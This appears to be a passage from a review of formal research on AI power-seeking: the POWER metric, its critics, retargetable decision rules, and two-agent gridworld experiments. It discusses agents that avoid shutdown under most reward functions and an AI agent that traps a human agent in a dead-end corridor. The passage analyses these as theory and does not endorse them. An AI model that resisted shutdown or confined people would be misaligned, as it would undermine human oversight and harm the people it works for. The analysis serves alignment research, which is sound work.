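Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They can accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy technical fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and would value them similarly. In that case, the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, and it is unclear why the number of states outside a shutdown state should.

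The second answer, which corresponds to the second row of the table, is more plausible for a real system. Counting reachable states can still be useful in that case, since the states an agent can reach by staying active may differ in ways that matter to many goals. But that claim needs an argument, whereas using IID rewards means assuming it from the start.

### The blog that nobody reads

A commenter called ofer used state descriptions to raise a more general objection, which Turner quotes and answers in *MDPs are not subjective*. In ofer's example, a student records every action they take in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. The student can then never return to an earlier state, because the blog keeps getting longer. The diagram of the MDP becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and all states have equal POWER. ofer argued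 that POWER therefore depends on arbitrary decisions about what to include in the state, unless one chooses the reward distribution carefully.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons on each of ten turns. On the first turn, one button permanently shuts down the agent's machinery and the other keeps it running. A log records all ten presses, even those that no longer have any effect, and its final state lasts forever. Each first press leaves 2⁹ = 512 possible final logs. If every log has its own random reward, POWER approaches 512/513 after either press as γ approaches 1. POWER is also equal at every other discount rate because the two halves of the tree have the same shape. Without the log, POWER after shutdown would be 1/2.

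A log that ends doesn't give every state the same POWER. A state with only one press left leads to two final logs, so its POWER is 2/3. Exact equality requires a log that never ends, and therefore infinitely many states. But the theory is already damaged if being shut down and being active have equal POWER on the same turn.

Adding the log makes POWER equal only if the log keeps recording after shutdown and the rewards depend on what it records. If the shut-down agent can't press any more buttons, its branch of the tree ends and its POWER is 1/2 again. If we carry over the original rewards, so that states differing only in their logs have the same reward, every POWER value stays as it was. In the version with equal POWER, nearly all the goals in the average are preferences between sequences of button presses, which have little to do with what happens in the world.

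Turner's reply is that the modeller has no free choice to make. An agent that engineers actually build receives its observations in a particular format, such as camera images or game screens, and sends out actions in another. These two encodings, together with how the environment responds, determine the MDP. (This assumes that what the agent observes next depends only on its current observation and action.)

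Turner uses the arcade game *Pac-Man* as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a terminal state, and a far-sighted agent avoids this for most reward functions. Turner rejects the objection that the game-over state could just as well be modelled as 5 googolplex different states. He argues that this encoding would be wrong because the agent does not receive 5 googolplex different game-over screens. If it did, and reward functions could assign them different values, most optimal policies would run into the ghost.

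This reply is a good answer to the charge that redescribing a given agent can produce any result. It also means accepting the first half of Thorstad's dilemma, since an agent built to distinguish thousands of dream states would usually go to Dreamland under IID rewards. But the reply is less helpful for systems that nobody has built yet, because predicting their behaviour requires guessing their encodings, and two reasonable designs for the same task may lead to different predictions.

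The encoding also does not determine the reward distribution. Under the encoding, two camera images with slightly different shadows are different states, but this does not imply that their rewards should be independent. A designer would nearly always want the two images to have almost the same reward. So for agents with rich observations, IID rewards are hard to defend as a description of likely goals, even if nobody disputes the MDP itself.

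### Agents that don't know their environment

Appendix C of the paper by Turner and colleagues drops the assumption of perfect planning. It uses a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy that the agent knows about. The suboptimal version of POWER is

**POWER^pol(s, γ) = E[(1−γ) · V^pol(s′, γ)],**

where V^pol is the value of the policy that pol returns and s′ is the next state under it. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

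The appendix applies it to the environment mentioned near the beginning, where two of the five terminal states are practically impossible to find by trial and error. Going left from the start leads to a choice between two terminal states that are easy to reach. Going right can lead to the two that are hard to find, but almost every action there leads to the fifth.

The scores given earlier for uniform rewards are for the start state, in the limit as γ approaches 1. The table also includes the states on the left and right.

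| What the agent knows | Start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three terminal states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Whether going left or right seeks more POWER depends on what the agent knows. For the agent in the middle row, going right leads to a single outcome, so going left seeks more POWER. For the agent that knows everything, going right seeks more. If the middle-row agent followed a heat map of ordinary POWER, it would go where it has the least control.

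An agent can also gain this kind of POWER by learning, without moving. POWER at the start rises by a third of a point from the first row to the last, even though the environment never changes.

The suboptimal version also has a different scale. Standard POWER under uniform rewards is never below 1/2, but an agent that reliably picks the worst of the five terminal states has a POWER of only 1/6. More importantly, the suboptimal version requires specifying pol for every reward function, in addition to the MDP and reward distribution that standard POWER needs. For a trained system, that means retraining or retargeting it for each sampled reward function and measuring how well it performs.

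### Choosing without optimising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) generalises the theorems about optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions. It treats an agent as a rule that takes some setting, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some relabelling always turns a setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

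Their introductory example is a simplified *Pac-Man* with three endings. The player either dies to a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The table shows how many of the six make death more likely than survival, and how many make it less likely.

| Decision rule | Death more likely | Survival more likely | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
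| Pick the ending with the highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick the ending with the lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick at random among endings worth at least 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ignore utility and pick any ending at random | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always die | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. These rules favour survival because two of the three endings require it. Even an agent that always picks what its utility function ranks lowest favours survival, so the result doesn't depend on the agent being good at pursuing its goals.

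The 2022 paper also makes "most" more precise. If n different relabelings each turn a setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second, and no two of the resulting settings coincide, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. In the first row of the table, n is 2, and four settings favour the second set while two favour the first. The 2021 paper left open whether more such relabelings guarantee a stronger tendency.

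The prediction depends on what one relabels, as Turner and Tadepalli show with the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts on a platform with five available actions. Suppose all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If the agent chooses based on rewards for immediate actions, at least four times as many reward functions favour the fatal actions as favour the ladder. If it chooses based on rewards for the screens that come later, most reward functions favour the ladder, because the player sees very few screens after dying. They consider the first kind of agent less worrying but also less useful.

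Turner and Tadepalli also compare learning algorithms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the game's first room, so changing the rewards for collecting items can't retarget it to other rooms. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will leave to fetch a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. If the key is worth more and the agent stays, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. From such cases, they speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

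### Do random rewards describe trained systems?

That step from reward settings to behaviour needs care. In a footnote to the same paper, Turner and Tadepalli warn that they speak only loosely when they treat a reward function as a trained agent's goal. They base this on Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that training does not necessarily produce a system that tries to maximise its reward. Reward determines how the learning algorithm adjusts the network during training, and the resulting network may perform well in training without aiming at reward in new situations.

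Thorstad, a critic of the theorems, draws a similar distinction between the function that training rewards a system for optimising and whatever the system learns to optimise internally, if anything. This distinction doesn't affect POWER calculations, which are about optimal policies by definition, but it does matter for interpreting optimality probability. Even if avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, training on randomly chosen reward functions wouldn't necessarily produce a shutdown-avoiding system 10 times out of 11.

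One could instead treat each reward function as a goal that a system might learn. The distribution should then reflect which goals training tends to produce. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took roughly this approach in 2023. Training data usually fit many reward functions, and their argument assumes, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, that the agent is equally likely to learn any of those that lead to optimal performance in training. Krakovna and Kramár then construct a new situation in which most of these reward functions don't favour shutdown, and conclude that the agent will probably avoid it.

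For example, suppose a far-sighted agent meets eleven terminal states that never appeared in training, one of which is shutdown. If training doesn't constrain their rewards, and every relabeling is equally likely, shutdown is best in only one case out of eleven. But if the agent learnt to obey stop commands elsewhere, and this behaviour carries over, the relabelings are no longer equally likely. The argument still assumes equal chances, but now among the reward functions that fit the training data instead of all reward functions. This assumption is also ambiguous if infinitely many reward functions fit. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests limiting rewards to a finite set of values, but this adds another modelling choice.

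*The Veto Variable* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to the theorems, similarly concludes that the later results still idealise the agent. They assume that its goal is compatible with its training, instead of assuming that it is perfectly optimal. The paper treats power-seeking as proved for optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions and as measured in small gridworld experiments. According to the paper, it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

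Thorstad goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that relabelings reveal little about how any agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to reassign the four values, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share but wouldn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

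The comparison works because a normal upbringing reliably gives people values of roughly this kind. Thorstad expects something similar from advanced AI systems, which could learn decent values even with imperfect training and moral understanding. The number of relabelings matters a great deal if training leaves an agent's values in new situations largely to chance, but it is irrelevant if Thorstad is right, because the relabelings are then remote possibilities. Calculating POWER can't settle which view is right, because an MDP with a reward distribution doesn't model how an agent acquires its goals.

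In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defends a limited role for such averages. Tarsney argues that if most possible goals favour some behaviour, and it is hard to be sure what goals a system has learnt, then developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. Tarsney is unsure how hard alignment will be, and so how much weight this argument deserves.

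Tarsney also finds that power often can't predict what an agent will do, even if it is useful for most goals. The analysis uses finite decision trees with arbitrary utilities for the final outcomes, so it doesn't depend on discounting or on rewards at each step. In many situations, no suitable notion of power ranks all the options without information about the agent's goals. POWER gives every state a number, but only after the modeller supplies that information as a reward distribution. Tarsney expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

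## What happens to POWER when a second agent shares the grid?

In every environment so far, only one agent had goals that varied. The tic-tac-toe opponent followed fixed rules. If a second agent learns and has its own goals, the optimal value in the definition of POWER is no longer well defined, because what the first agent can achieve depends on what the second does, which may in turn depend on what the first does.

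A natural remedy is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent could do better by changing only its own, but there can be several equilibria with different values. Suppose two agents each pick left or right. Each gets 1 if both pick left, 0.5 if both pick right, and 0 if they differ. Both picking left is an equilibrium, and so is both picking right, because an agent that switched alone would get 0. The value of the situation to each agent could therefore be 1 or 0.5.

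*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 project by Stavrianos that Turner supervised, covers games where everyone moves once. In it, a player's POWER is the highest reward the player could expect, averaged over the player's possible goals, with the other players' strategies held fixed. For example, suppose two players each show a coin. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, because the first always wins and the second could always win by switching to tails. If both toss their coins fairly, neither can expect more than 1/2, and their POWER adds up to 1.

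Stavrianos proves that when the players' rewards always add up to a constant, their total POWER is at least that constant, and equals it at a Nash equilibrium. So at equilibrium, where no player is making mistakes that others could exploit, one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. A reader found this obvious. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious, because he had at first expected total POWER to be constant for all strategies, and the coin game is a counterexample.

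### One agent learns after the other

The theorem covers players whose goals are directly opposed. In 2022, Harris and co-workers asked what happens when two agents on a grid have unrelated goals. To avoid choosing between equilibria, they fixed the order in which the agents learn. Agent H stands for a human, and Agent A stands for a powerful AI system that learns so much faster that the human's policy seems fixed by comparison.

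A state is now a joint state, meaning a pair of positions, so the 3×3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states. Both agents see the joint state and move at the same time. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H and R_A. Each gives every joint state a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Find the optimal policy for Agent H under R_H while Agent A moves at random.
3. Freeze Agent H's policy and find the optimal policy for Agent A under R_A.
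4. Let both agents follow these policies, and compute the value that each gets from every joint state.
5. Convert these values to POWER as for a single agent, averaging over many pairs of reward functions.

In symbols,

**POWER_H(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]**

**POWER_A(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s)]**

where V_H and V_A are the values when both agents follow the policies from steps 2 and 3. (Harris and simonsdsuo print R_A in the formula for Agent H. Both rewards average 1/2, so the slip would not change the expected result.)

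The two formulas look alike but measure different things. Agent A's policy is optimal given what Agent H does, so its POWER is the ordinary single-agent measure in an environment that includes Agent H. Agent H's policy was optimal only while Agent A moved at random. Its POWER is therefore closer to the suboptimal version in the previous section, and measures how well Agent H's old policy performs after Agent A has optimized its own policy in response.

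### How to read the plots

A heat map of joint states is a grid of grids. For the 31-cell maze, it contains 31 small copies of the maze, arranged in the shape of the maze. Each copy's place in the arrangement gives Agent A's position, which is also marked by a red square inside the copy. The cells within the copy give Agent H's position. Comparing cells within one copy shows how Agent H's position matters, and comparing the same cell across copies shows how Agent A's position matters. Each agent's POWER has its own map.

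The other kind of plot, which the team calls an alignment plot, is a scatter plot with one point per joint state. It shows Agent H's POWER on the horizontal axis and Agent A's on the vertical axis. If the points slope upwards, states that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other. The team summarises this relationship with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, and calls a negative value "instrumental misalignment".

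### Identical and unrelated goals

When both agents have the same reward function, they always receive the same reward. Their POWER is therefore equal in every joint state, and plotting one agent's POWER against the other's gives a straight line with a correlation of 1. In the heat map, Agent H has a POWER of 0.9139 when it is in the centre of the 3×3 grid and Agent A is in a corner, but 0.9206 when they swap places. Agent A's freedom of movement is worth more to both agents because Agent A plans around what Agent H will actually do.

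When the agents' goals are unrelated, the correlation on the 3×3 grid is about −0.5. Agent H still has the most POWER in the centre, but now it has more when Agent A is in a corner. Agent A also has the most POWER in the centre, and its POWER hardly depends on where Agent H is. The agents can pass through each other in this experiment, so neither can block the other.

This happens because each reward in step 1 belongs to a pair of positions. Whenever Agent A moves, Agent H faces a new set of rewards, as Harris and simonsdsuo point out in a footnote. We can work out the consequences exactly for very short-sighted agents. Suppose Agent H can be in any of k cells after its next step, and Agent A in any of m.

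Agent H learned to expect random moves from Agent A, so it averages each of its k cells' rewards over Agent A's m possible moves and picks the cell with the highest average. Agent A knows which cell Agent H will pick and takes the best of its own m rewards, so Agent A's POWER is m/(m+1) regardless of Agent H's position. Agent A's choice depends only on R_A, which is independent of R_H, so the move is effectively random for Agent H. Agent H's POWER is therefore the expected maximum of k averages, each taken over m uniform draws.

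| | Agent A has 3 possible next cells | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER of Agent H with 3 possible next cells | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| POWER of Agent H with 4 | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.633 |
| POWER of Agent H with 5 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.650 |
| POWER of Agent A | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |

Agent H's POWER falls from left to right because an average of more rewards varies less, as in the earlier example with a random choice among nine copies of a state. Across the 81 joint states of the 3×3 grid, the correlation computed from these numbers is −0.61 in the limit as γ approaches 0, not far from the published figure.

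If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, the correlation would be zero. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, and the 81 joint states include every pair of positions exactly once. So when the agents can't block each other's moves, the negative correlation comes entirely from making each agent's rewards depend on the other's position.

### How much alignment is enough?

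The team also tested partly aligned goals. With probability β the two agents received identical reward functions, and otherwise they received unrelated ones, which makes the correlation between their rewards equal to β. On the 3×3 grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER values rose from about −0.5 at β = 0 to 1 at β = 1, crossing zero at roughly β = 0.2.

At β = 0.2, the AI system has exactly the human's goal one time in five and an unrelated goal the other four times, so this result does not mean that a weak resemblance between every pair of goals would be enough. A state's POWER is then β times its value with identical goals plus 1−β times its value with unrelated goals, so the crossing point depends on how widely the two sets of values vary across states. The team warns that the curve depends strongly on how one mixes the goals. It also warns against using a correlation between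 rewards to measure alignment in practice. Two reward functions can be highly correlated overall even though the AI system's highest-reward state is one of the human's worst, and an optimal AI system would head for that state.

### The maze, with and without collisions

Harris and simonsdsuo then used the maze from the single-agent heat maps, with unrelated goals and 31 × 31 = 961 joint states, and found the same pattern. A short-sighted Agent H (γ = 0.1) has the most POWER when it is at a junction and Agent A is at a dead end. In the two joint states mentioned in the section on sampling, Agent H is in the same cell. Its POWER is 0.680 when Agent A is in a corridor cell and 0.653 when Agent A is at a junction. If Agent H's cell is a three-way junction, the table above gives 0.673 and 0.649, so the averaging effect accounts for nearly all of the difference.

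They also ran the maze with a rule that the agents cannot share a cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states. The rule has opposite effects at the two discount rates.

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule weakens the negative correlation. Two agents in adjacent cells each block one of the other's moves, so both have less POWER than in similar positions further apart. These joint states are bad for both agents, which raises the correlation. The rule also reverses the order of the two positions above, because in the first, Agent A now blocks Agent H's move to the left.

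Harris and simonsdsuo describe the short-sighted agents as collaborating to avoid each other, but the maps don't fully support this. Although both agents would have more POWER if they kept apart, very short-sighted agents don't head for states with more POWER, as the maze junctions showed.

### The dead-end corridor

For far-sighted agents, the rule makes the correlation more negative, and the heat maps show where the change comes from. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right. When Agent H is in either of two cells in the corridor and Agent A is two steps from where it could block the exit, Agent H's POWER is much lower than elsewhere and Agent A's is at its highest. These joint states appear as a handful of points in the top left of the scatter plot.

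Agent A gains from trapping Agent H even though their goals are unrelated, probably because Agent A's rewards depend on both agents' positions. Normally Agent H's policy determines where Agent H goes, but Agent A can stand at the exit and keep it in the corridor. This preserves pairs of positions that would otherwise end when Agent H moved away. If Agent A's rewards depended only on its own cell, trapping Agent H would be useful only for keeping it out of the way.

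The order of learning also makes the trap more effective. Agent H learned while Agent A moved at random, so it had no reason to learn to avoid a deliberate blockade, and it can't change its policy once Agent A has learned to mount one. Harris and simonsdsuo report that in early, unpublished tests, the behaviour assigned to Agent A in step 2 affected the results fairly strongly. Agent H usually became easier to exploit when Agent A followed a fixed routine at that stage instead of moving at random.

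When they tried different discount rates, they were surprised that signs of the trap appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. Some of the abruptness may come from the γ scale, which also makes changes at long horizons look sudden in the single-agent plots.

A reader asked about bargaining, giving the example of a car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, although both sides know the buyer would have gone higher. This commitment removes options but improves the buyer's bargaining position. Harris replied that the corridor is similar, because Agent A can confine Agent H only by staying at the exit itself. According to the maps, Agent A benefits from being able to block the corridor but would rather keep its own options open than do so.

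### Do agents with unrelated goals compete by default?

The team concludes that they do, at least in the settings it examined, and Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. All five published correlations for unrelated goals are negative, but they come from one 3×3 grid and one maze, and all use IID rewards over joint positions. Harris and simonsdsuo describe the findings as existence proofs and say it would be good news if the pattern were not robust. They suggest trying sparser rewards, with most states worth little and a few worth a great deal.

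The choice of joint rewards is the most important limitation, though it isn't unreasonable. People care about what others do with a shared world, and if an AI system can rearrange things that a person cares about, its freedom makes the person's future harder to control. The experiments capture this, but they don't establish that agents would be in conflict if each mainly cared about its own affairs and neither could obstruct the other.

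Most of the conflict here is also one-sided, whereas "compete" suggests that it is mutual. Agent H would benefit if Agent A were confined to a dead end, but Agent A is nearly indifferent to where Agent H goes. Only in the corridor case does Agent A clearly gain from Agent H's loss. A single correlation coefficient can't distinguish these situations, and it can fail to reveal conflict at all. The team gives the example of two friends playing the building game *Minecraft*, who may benefit from most of the same states but still both want the same block of gold.

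The correlation coefficient also doesn't measure how large the differences in POWER are. Doubling or halving them all would leave it unchanged, so the figures of −0.54 and −0.32 don't show that short-sighted agents have more to lose from each other than far-sighted ones do.

Even a large conflict of interest between the agents would not show how they will act. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates two claims that Nick Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis combines. The first is that certain things would help an agent reach many different goals, and the second is that agents will therefore pursue them. POWER correlations are evidence about the first claim. Testing the second would require following the agents' actual paths. Harris suggests such an experiment for single agents, which would record POWER at each state an agent visits on the way to its goal.

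### Equal opponents and later work

Other readers asked about situations the training scheme leaves out. One asked how the definition would apply to chess, where a strong position lets a player respond to whatever the opponent does. The team answered that the definition isn't very useful there, because it would pit a human with a fixed strategy against a far superior machine. Another reader doubted that AI systems would learn so much faster than people in the near term. The team agreed and said the scheme suits that limiting case better than the transition to it.

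A third reader asked whether two agents with identical goals might still fight to preserve themselves if neither understood the other well. The scheme can't address this either, because Agent H never considers that Agent A might learn, and Agent A knows Agent H's policy perfectly.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the two-agent experiments, but later projects have studied similar questions with other measures. Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that tries to help the user. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal cell, which then moves. Because each reward depends only on the agent's own position, these grids avoid the joint rewards behind most of the negative correlations above. The researchers track everyone's empowerment as the assistant learns, to see whether helping the user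 leaves the bystander with less influence.

Heitzig and Potham replace the frozen policy with a model of human behaviour that also allows for social norms. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for penalising concentrations of power when training teams that share a task. Agents trained only for reward can come to depend on one member whose failure or hostility would ruin the result for everyone. The penalty can make the team more robust to failures, attacks and changes in its members' incentives.
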